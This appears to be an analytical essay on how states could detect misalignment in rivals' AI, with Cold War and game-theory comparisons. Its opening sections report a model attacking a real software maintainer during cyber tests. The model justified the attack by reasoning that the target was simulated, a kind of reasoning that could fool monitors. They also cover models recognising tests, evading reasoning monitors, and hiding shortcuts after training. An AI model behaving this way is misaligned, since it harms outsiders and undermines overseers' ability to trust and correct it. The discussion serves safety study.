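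In October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis in which they replayed the most serious run without a real internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts the misconduct in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays from early in the run. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the edited record showed it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests the model had built up a kind of momentum.

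AISI's replays began later, just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either questioned the model or let it continue. When questioned after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued with its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 edits. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. A developer who had only questioned the model would have wrongly expected it not to attack.

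Mythos 5 often justified the attack by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked it and other models whether the maintainer was real, all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5's reasoning was motivated, probably by a strong drive to finish the task. Motivated reasoning makes misconduct harder to catch, because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the same excuse. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

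The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges to see how widespread the problem was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task and, when a model held back, looked at why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
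| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring. That model mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack.

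### Models that recognise a test

Mythos 5 attacked when its chances were poor and its testers could read its records, so it did not act like a system waiting for a good opportunity. The incident is closer to the early accidents in Bostrom's story, and the much lower rates for later Claude models look like the encouraging trend that follows those accidents.

*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree about that trend. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models.

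A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may look more dangerous than it is, because it might attack a target it would spare if it thought the target was real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, while the newer Claude models' low rates may understate the danger. Correcting these rates would require knowing how each model behaves without such suspicions, which is what the test was meant to measure.

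Warning signs seem to be getting harder for developers to detect. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and takes similar scores as a sign that developers are falling behind.

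That inference is plausible but uncertain, because a model can recognise a test and behave no differently. Tests often look artificial, and a model can notice this without having bad intentions. OpenAI had already acknowledged the underlying limit in September, when it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In the earlier calculation, evaluation awareness could lower the 60 percent towards 25, but nobody has measured how far it does so in any current model.

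### How training can remove the sign and leave the danger

Developers can also accidentally hide a warning sign from themselves. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read it for evidence of misconduct, such as shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. If developers penalise shortcuts during training and mistakenly penalise the model's written reasoning as well, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Its written reasoning may look the same in both cases.

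Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would think the penalty was working. Training makes the model less likely to write what is penalised, so its reasoning can mislead people even if it has no plan to deceive them.

Developers could also train away warning signs deliberately, with good intentions. An engineer who sees a model writing about cheating has reason to train it to stop writing about it, and the records will look better afterwards. In a secret national project, fewer outsiders could ask whether the model had stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. Commanders eager to deploy the system before a rival does would have reason to accept the better-looking records.

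### Why an outsider starts with less

AISI and Anthropic had the complete records of the July incident and could replay it, yet they still explain the newer models' better behaviour differently. A rival government would normally have neither advantage. It may be able to test a released model, but only the developer would see signs that appear in training or secret use. Even if the rival saw an attack on its own networks, it would be in the same position as the maintainer, who could tell that the code was malicious but would have had trouble working out what had sent it or why.

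The developer's uncertainty also limits what others learn. Engineers who cannot tell whether a system's behaviour is a bug or part of a plan may wait for better evidence before alerting their government, unless a rule already specifies what they must report. The government may then wait before telling a rival.

A rival can infer little from hearing of no warning signs. Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that it learns of only half the signs the developer sees. If it hears of none, it should lower its estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 8, while a developer who has looked and found no sign can lower its own to 5. If dangerous systems also hide the sign from their developers, as in the second version of the calculation, the rival's estimate stays at almost 10 percent.

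## What one state can observe of another state's AI

A government can watch a rival state's data centres from outside, read what the rival's companies publish, test the models they release, spy on them, listen to people who leave them, and study incidents that reach its own networks. Most of these sources reveal much more about what a foreign system can do than about whether anyone controls it.

### Data centres and published reports

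Satellites can photograph a data centre under construction, and grid data can show roughly how much electricity it uses once running. Trade records and smuggling cases give some idea of how many advanced chips a country has. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate how large a model the country could train. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a plan for a possible US government project, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends tracking Chinese progress partly in this way.

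These observations tell a state little about whether another state's AI is misaligned. An obedient system uses as much electricity as one that only pretends to be obedient. If a system began using computers without permission, power consumption might rise, but from outside the increase would look like a planned training run.

Published reports are more useful, at least about American models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of their models' misconduct in tests, so the Chinese government can learn, without spying, that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes evades monitors. Chinese companies have published fewer such accounts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on the model's cyber skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

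In August, however, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai was warning about what hackers could do with the model, but the same ability is also a selling point. A company has less to gain from announcing that its model disobeys instructions.

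### American tests of Chinese models

Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, so American officials can test them directly. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

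CAISI's 2026 evaluations also estimate how many months a model is behind. The testers download the parameters, run the model on their own servers, and reproduce some of the developer's published scores to check that they have set it up properly. They then give it tasks from several fields and analyse the results with a method borrowed from school examinations:

chance that a model solves a task = σ(capability of the model − difficulty of the task)

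Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The testers find the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then look for an earlier American model of similar capability. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5 this way, and so arrived at its eight-month lag.

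V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

V4 Pro looked stronger on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, where it was about as capable as American models only two months older. But DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Some of CAISI's results show how much the choice of test matters.

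| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| Breaking into practice systems (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 44% | 78% |

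The two models are far apart on the two tests with unpublished questions, which would be expected if developers had trained on public questions or similar ones. But the gap is even larger on the public break-in test, so such training cannot fully explain the pattern. The mathematics test is also too easy to separate the two models. A government that relied on the first three rows would think China had almost caught up.

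Even a careful estimate can soon be out of date. In July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack on the test. The strongest models succeeded in an average of 20.

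Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). In September, an American developer judged Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, according to a report that the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) wrote with the House select committee on China. An official who relied on the July figures would have badly underestimated Z.ai's models two months later, even though Z.ai had published the parameters of both GLM models.

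### Testing for misalignment across borders

The American evaluations covered capability, resistance to attack and safeguards, and such tests can reveal some dangers. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks but did not refuse to help with any of ten exploit-building tasks. These tests measure what people can make a model do, but do not examine whether it would pursue goals of its own.

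CAISI may not have been asked to look for misalignment in Chinese models. NIST lists the centre's tasks as assessing capabilities, the adoption of foreign AI, international competition, security vulnerabilities and foreign influence, but does not mention misalignment. The shortage of American evidence therefore reflects the testers' priorities as well as how hard misalignment is to study.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute, included American models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered seven risks, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed the laboratory's red line for any of them, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone, an early warning level, for deception or self-replication. Concordia AI also compares American and Chinese models, and the risks it monitors include loss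 of control.

The United States can examine China's open-weight models more closely than China can examine the strongest American models, though China can read more about the American ones. Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model, read its reasoning, and replay one situation thousands of times with small changes, much as AISI did with Mythos 5. Chinese testers can usually reach the best American models only through their developers' servers, where filters may block the request. CAISI tested American models with such filters switched off, but a foreign government could hardly expect the same access.

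Having a model's parameters does not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, in which the model recognises that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near American levels within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 as another model that showed this awareness.

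A foreign tester may also fail to create the conditions in which a model behaves differently. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found the model highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed this. CAISI's testers knew that censorship was likely and which language to try, but they would have no such guide to a misaligned goal that appeared only when the model had access to a military network. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. The committee is arguing for reducing American use of these models, but its warning applies equally to American models in China.

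Testing a released model gives no direct evidence about an unreleased one. At most, it allows a guess about a successor built by the same people with similar methods. A national AGI system used for military planning would probably never be released, and its developers might train it on secret data and for tasks that no public model performs. Access to released models could also shrink. According to the House committee's report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave American testers with older ones.

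### Spies, insiders and incidents

Spies could learn about both the capabilities and any misalignment of another state's AI. They would know much of what a laboratory's engineers knew if they obtained its internal test reports. If they stole an unreleased model's parameters, they could test it as thoroughly as an open-weight model, though without the records of its training and use.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, described security at leading American laboratories as shockingly lax and Chinese laboratories as harder to infiltrate. If that is still true, China sees more of American secret work than the United States sees of China's.

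A state may also plant false information. According to the essay, governments are likely to understate their progress so that rivals do not sabotage it. A forged report of misalignment would be harder to expose than a forged claim about capability, because the other side could not check it against chip counts or test scores.

A model's engineers are usually the first to notice a new danger, so an engineer who defects or leaks is one of the few people who could warn a foreign government early that a system is misbehaving. But a defector may exaggerate to seem valuable. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving worried engineers a protected way to dissent inside the project, with somebody to speak for them anonymously. If this worked, fewer engineers would feel they had to go outside the project, which would make it safer but leave other states with less information.

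A state sometimes gets evidence about another state's AI without looking for it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committee cites, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But anyone can download such a model, so identifying the model did not identify the attacker. The breaches are also evidence of misuse rather than misalignment, because a person apparently chose to use a tool made for breaking in.

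### Why the visible indicators can mislead

A government can see more outward signs of a rival AI's capability than of its misalignment, but it can still misread them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. This requires a state to know when a rival's project has become threatening. An AI Frontiers essay argues that neither the United States nor China can count on knowing this, mainly because computing power, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress.

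A better algorithm can make up for fewer chips. DeepSeek used far less infrastructure for its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American companies used for theirs, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. An analyst counting chips might miss such an advance, or might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence.

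A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before foreign analysts had worked out what had happened. The analysts would also have many places to watch, since according to the essay at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the rival has reason to treat any spying as an attempt to get ahead.

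The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the MAIM proposal's red lines are unclear and that states cannot monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

R1 may be a weaker example than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people dispute its advertised training cost, and cites later analysis suggesting that a simple projection of existing trends would have predicted its performance. If so, analysts had the evidence and failed to use it. But this is easier to say afterwards, and a projection will miss a breakthrough that departs from the trend.

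Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help in the far future, when AI development needs fewer computers and can be less centralised. One objection in the essay is that these tools do not exist and may arrive too late. For now, the largest training runs need big sites that use a lot of power, and these are hard to hide even if their purpose is not obvious.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect capable states to threaten any AI project they perceive as an imminent danger to their survival. On this account, deterrence might not require accurate observation, since a government may hold back because it knows its rivals are suspicious. But states that act on suspicion will sometimes act against a harmless project. Chip counts may show that a rival is trying to build superintelligence, but they are much less likely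 to show whether it is a month or two years away, and the case for sabotage depends on that difference.

### Verification by agreement

States could learn more by agreeing to monitor each other. The simplest method is on-site inspection, which works fairly well for nuclear power. Inspectors measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, because reactors need less enrichment than bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that data centres offer no equivalent measurement, since forbidden computations look just like permitted ones. Inspectors could still count chips or confirm that a site had been shut down. But inspections would also reveal the host's hardware, building layout and probably some of its defences, all of which would help a saboteur.

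States could also build the checks into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes two designs that the research organisation RAND has studied. A chip with offline licensing works only while it holds a valid licence, and a "fixed set" design stops chips from being joined into large clusters. A more flexible device could enforce whatever rules the states had agreed and block forbidden operations. Similar devices could report how much computing a site had done, without an inspector present.

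RAND thought such mechanisms were possible in principle but several years from use. An initial report on the flexible device estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work. That is twice the longest recent estimate of the American lead, and it excludes the time needed to make the chips and install them in a rival's data centres.

Chip reports would expose when a country trained its models and on what scale. A government might also fear that the reporting device contained a hidden switch that would let its rival turn off the computers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Washington hire the American chipmaker NVIDIA to speed up the device's development. This might produce a good device sooner, but Beijing would have reason to distrust one made by an American company.

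Inspections and chip reports could confirm that a state had paused a training run, but not whether the resulting system was misaligned, since the same amount of computing can produce a safe model or a dangerous one.

To test each other's models without giving away secrets, states would need secure joint testing. The developer would load its model onto a sealed machine that both sides had examined, and the foreign testers would add their questions in encrypted form. The machine would release only an agreed result, such as a score, so the testers would not get the model's parameters and the developer would not see the questions. Both sides would also need proof that the tested model was the one in actual use, which is difficult to get without something like a report from the chips running it.

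Friendly states already do simpler versions of this. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models before release, and they jointly tested Kimi K3, whose developer is from neither country. But they could run only some of their usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Rivals would face tighter restrictions, and the sealed machine they would need is still a research project.

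Even if a test is well sealed, its score reveals how capable a secret system is, which may be what its owner most wants to hide. The questions could reveal what the testers fear, and detailed questions about biological weapons could be dangerous in themselves. For misalignment, a single score would also be a poor substitute for transcripts, which investigators needed to understand Mythos 5, and a model that can recognise tests may recognise this one.

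In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to test ways of checking a limit on underground nuclear explosions. Hastings-Woodhouse uses it to argue that adversaries can share verification technology while still competing. However, a large explosion shakes the ground, so other states can detect it even if no one reports it, an advantage that AI verification lacks.

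### An intelligence body separate from the builders

Until such methods exist, each government will depend largely on its own analysts, who may have reasons to skew their estimates. A project that wants more money and fewer restrictions benefits if its leaders believe a rival is about to overtake it. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that a US AGI project leave the assessment of foreign progress to a body strictly separate from the teams building the system, perhaps an office in the Defense Department. Some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed that project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress.

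The body would combine public information with secret intelligence and prepare plans for crises. Separation would remove one motive for exaggeration, but an office that exists to track a threat also benefits when the threat seems large. It would also need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the builders. It could borrow engineers for short periods, or circulate its forecasts within government so that others could later check them against what the rival built. Neither arrangement would help much if political leaders had already decided that they were losing.

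Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a separate body track energy use, export controls, chip smuggling, and important companies and researchers. These indicators all concern capability, though the body could also collect signs that a foreign system was out of control. The crisis plans cover an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and a coup inside the American project, but not evidence that a Chinese system has escaped its owners' control.

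## How states interpret danger in a rival's technology

An American office that had planned only for Chinese progress could get good evidence that a Chinese system had escaped and mistake it for evidence of a Chinese attack. Analysts in Beijing could make the same mistake about an American system. Evidence about a rival's technology usually fits several explanations, and people tend to prefer the one they already expected. Governments also have reasons to mislead each other, so they may disbelieve a true warning.

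### Expectations and ambiguous evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed fourteen hypotheses about how governments misjudge each other. He starts by observing that decision-makers fit new information into beliefs they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. In one experiment he cites, people took longer to recognise playing cards whose suit and colour did not match, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

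Jervis does not think it is necessarily irrational to fit new evidence into existing beliefs. No theory explains every observation, and scientists who dropped a well-supported theory at the first result it could not explain would make no progress. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, but according to Jervis both men fitted each German move into what they already believed. A defence ministry that mistakes an escaped AI for an attack may likewise be reasoning sensibly from a mistaken view of its rival.

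Evidence can also seem to confirm a belief without testing it. In 1940, Britain and Norway detected German ships moving towards Norway and expected them to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted that expectation, but it fitted an invasion of Norway equally well. In the opening example, the odd traffic from a data centre fits both an escape and preparations for an attack. To tell which was happening, analysts would need evidence they would expect in one case but not the other, such as the owners trying to disconnect their own site.

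Officials also tend to think a rival is more hostile and better coordinated than it is. Suspicion is part of some officials' jobs, and being suspicious feels safe. Officials who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that a rival acts out of fear of them. They see another government's final decision but not the quarrels and mistakes behind it, so they look for a plan. This makes them less likely to accept that an AI accident was an accident. They may also mistake a private company's accident for government policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

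Jervis concedes that too much suspicion may do less harm than too much trust. The comparison changes if a rival has lost control of its system, because threatening the rival will not deter the system and may stop the rival from asking for help.

Even people on the same side can misread a plain message. In November 1941, Washington warned the American commander in Hawaii to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside, but he thought it meant sabotage. AI terms can be misread in the same way. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, while most specialists use it only for AI far beyond human ability. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used "SI" when he described the Trump-Xi understanding on military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official who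 took the term in its specialist sense might conclude that the understanding did not apply to any existing system.

### Why a true warning can sound like a trick

Even unbiased states can misjudge a rival. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states ever fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect $30 from war, so both would do better by taking $50 each. But if each is certain it will win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

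Rival states could correct mistaken estimates of each other's strength by sharing what they know about their own forces. But a state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it to keep a military advantage. In 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan partly because it did not know how good the Japanese army and intelligence service were. Japan could not easily have proved their quality without giving away some of its advantage.

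Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. In Fearon's model, such a message has no effect, because the listener knows that the sender would always choose the words that brought the best response. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, and the German government already expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg.

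Now suppose that state A warns state B that B's new model is unsafe. B must decide whether A is sincere or just wants B to slow down. As in the earlier calculation, B starts with a 10 percent estimate that the model is dangerous, and A's testers would see a warning sign in 60 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones. A sincere A warns only when its testers see the sign, while a scheming A always warns. If B thinks the two equally likely, then:

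chance of a warning about a dangerous model = ½ × 60% + ½ × 100% = 80%

chance of a warning about a safe model = ½ × 20% + ½ × 100% = 60%

The warning raises B's estimate from 10 percent to about 13. The estimate would have risen to 25 percent if B had been sure that A was sincere, and stayed at 10 if B had been sure that A was scheming. Exposing A's motive would not show that the model was safe, because A may want B to slow down and also be right about the model.

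Cheap talk can convey information when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes (Wolitzky, 2024), explains a standard model. Suppose the danger is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. B wants its level of caution to equal the danger, and A wants B to be 0.1 more cautious than that. If B believed exact figures, A would inflate them. But A can credibly tell B whether the danger is above or below 0.3. B then chooses the middle of the range, 0.15 for a low warning and 0.65 for a high one. When the danger is exactly 0.3, A would like B's caution to be 0.4, which is equally far from B's two choices, so A gains nothing by lying on either side of the line. If A wanted B to be 0.25 or more too cautious, its warnings would convey no information.

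Two rivals that both fear a loss of control might therefore believe each other's rough warnings but not precise ones. In another example from the notes, a seller who would say anything to make a sale can still truthfully tell a buyer which of two goods is better, if the seller does not mind which one the buyer takes. Similarly, A might credibly tell B which of B's two models was more dangerous, even if A would be pleased to see B pause either.

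### Paying for credibility

A can also do something that an insincere state would find too expensive. Suppose A paused its own similar model while B investigated. If only a sincere A would pay that price, B could treat the warning as honest and raise its estimate to 25 percent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal:

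| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | What state A might do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly promise to put its own models through the same test |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Build a facility for such tests |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Keep accounting for the chips in its data centres, to show it is not racing ahead during B's pause |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering the money | Invest in models that people can interpret more easily |

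Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give two reasons why such signals may fail. An aggressive government might think dominance worth almost any sacrifice, so it could make the sacrifice a signal requires and break its word later. A sincere government might also change its aims because its leaders changed or it became much stronger. The same doubts apply to warnings, since State A might gladly pause its own work for a month if this delayed State B by six. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's theory to AI, also treats the difficulty of making binding promises as a greater danger than private information.

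State A can make a warning about AI more credible to its rival, state B, by giving B the exact instructions that made a model misbehave. B can then run them itself, so A's motive matters much less. But the instructions might reveal how A tests models, or that A has stolen a copy of B's model. If the failure is rare or depends on conditions that B cannot reproduce, B's engineers may find nothing and conclude that A invented it.

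State A's testers have good reasons to look for flaws that State B's engineers overlook. The testers have no release date to meet or earlier decision to defend, and finding a serious flaw would help their own country. But anyone who tries enough unusual instructions can make almost any model look bad, so B should ask how many tests A ran before it found the failure.

B's government has reasons to dismiss whatever A finds. Admitting a flaw could reduce B's exports and prestige, embarrass the officials who approved the model, and let A take the lead. The government may also sincerely believe engineers who have tested the model for months. Jervis observes that governments usually attribute a rival's unwelcome behaviour to the rival's motives and rarely to their own actions. If B did the same, it would discuss A's ambitions when it should be checking the model.

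### Five Cold War cases

Secrecy and rivalry also surrounded nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. In some cases foreigners missed a real danger, and in one they believed in a danger that did not exist.

| Case | Did outsiders see a danger? | Did they believe it? | Did they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Yes, by about 1960 | Yes, but the CIA later doubted the true cause | The CIA kept its account secret |
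| Missile gap, 1957–61 | They saw one that did not exist | Widely | It shaped American policy until better evidence arrived |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Months later | The US government did, but some scientists did not | Washington accused Moscow, which denied it |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Mostly not at the time | Some did, later | President Reagan wanted to ask the Soviets directly |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | In Sweden, within two days | Yes | Sweden asked Moscow for an explanation |

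On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste overheated and exploded at the Mayak weapons plant near Kyshtym in the Urals. The authorities emptied more than 20 villages without explaining why. Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the accident from informants and aerial photographs. He says the documents stayed secret to avoid harming the young nuclear industry or raising questions about the US government's own site at Hanford. The émigré scientist Zhores Medvedev told the Western public about the accident in 1976.

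CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret memo to the agency's director, casts doubt on the "clear picture". The memo dismisses a massive explosion in a waste store as "scientifically incredible", but Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that Moscow admitted to just that in 1989. The agency may have known for years that an accident had contaminated the area but misunderstood the cause. The memo also advises against publishing the CIA's version, because the agency might be drawn into the American debate over nuclear power and waste storage. That motive supports part of Rabl's account. A government that noticed an accident in a rival's AI could have the same reason to stay silent if its own companies used similar methods.

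During the missile gap scare, American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental missiles. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) acknowledges that intelligence estimates contributed to the scare, but attributes it to the impression made by Soviet missile and space launches from 1957. People also compared the missiles the Soviet Union might build with those the United States had planned. In 1961, material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, had little immediate effect on the estimates because, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, it conflicted with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure of him. That September, analysts lowered their estimate of operational Soviet missiles from between 140 and 200 to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

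A CIA history (1975) attributes the dispute over the missile gap to missing information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs had supplied by late 1961. Photographs cannot settle a dispute about AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect rivals to disagree about which is stronger, so both might enter a war expecting to win.

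In April 1979, maintenance staff at a secret biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter. Anthrax spores drifted over the city and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified records to trace how the news spread. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany published the first report in October. As more reports followed, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepts they had held since the spring and noticed roadblocks and decontamination trucks.

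In 1980 the US government said there were "disturbing indications" that an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk involved a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, as Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he was unconvinced. Most of the sources were second-hand, and an American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The same US intelligence agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain", a charge that investigators later found unsubstantiated. As late as 1988, Meselson called the Soviet explanation plausible.

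President Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992, and Meselson was then able to visit. He and his team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. The American government had been right about the leak, but it had underestimated the weapons programme, and its accusations had not stopped the Soviet Union from setting up a new plant in Kazakhstan. Moscow could not admit the accident without admitting the programme, and a state whose secret military AI went wrong might face the same problem.

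Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that the Soviet Union suspended air traffic and put its forces on higher alert until the exercise ended. American analysts disagreed about whether Soviet leaders were really afraid, and an official historical note published by the National Security Archive shows that some thought the fear was propaganda. That suspicion was reasonable, because Moscow could gain sympathy by sounding frightened. The suspicion also fits Jervis's point that people who know their own intentions are peaceful seldom realise how threatening they look.

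In 1984, the CIA played down the danger. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015). Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was. According to documents in another National Security Archive collection, Reagan had come to think that the Soviets might fear the United States, and he wanted to discuss this with them in person.

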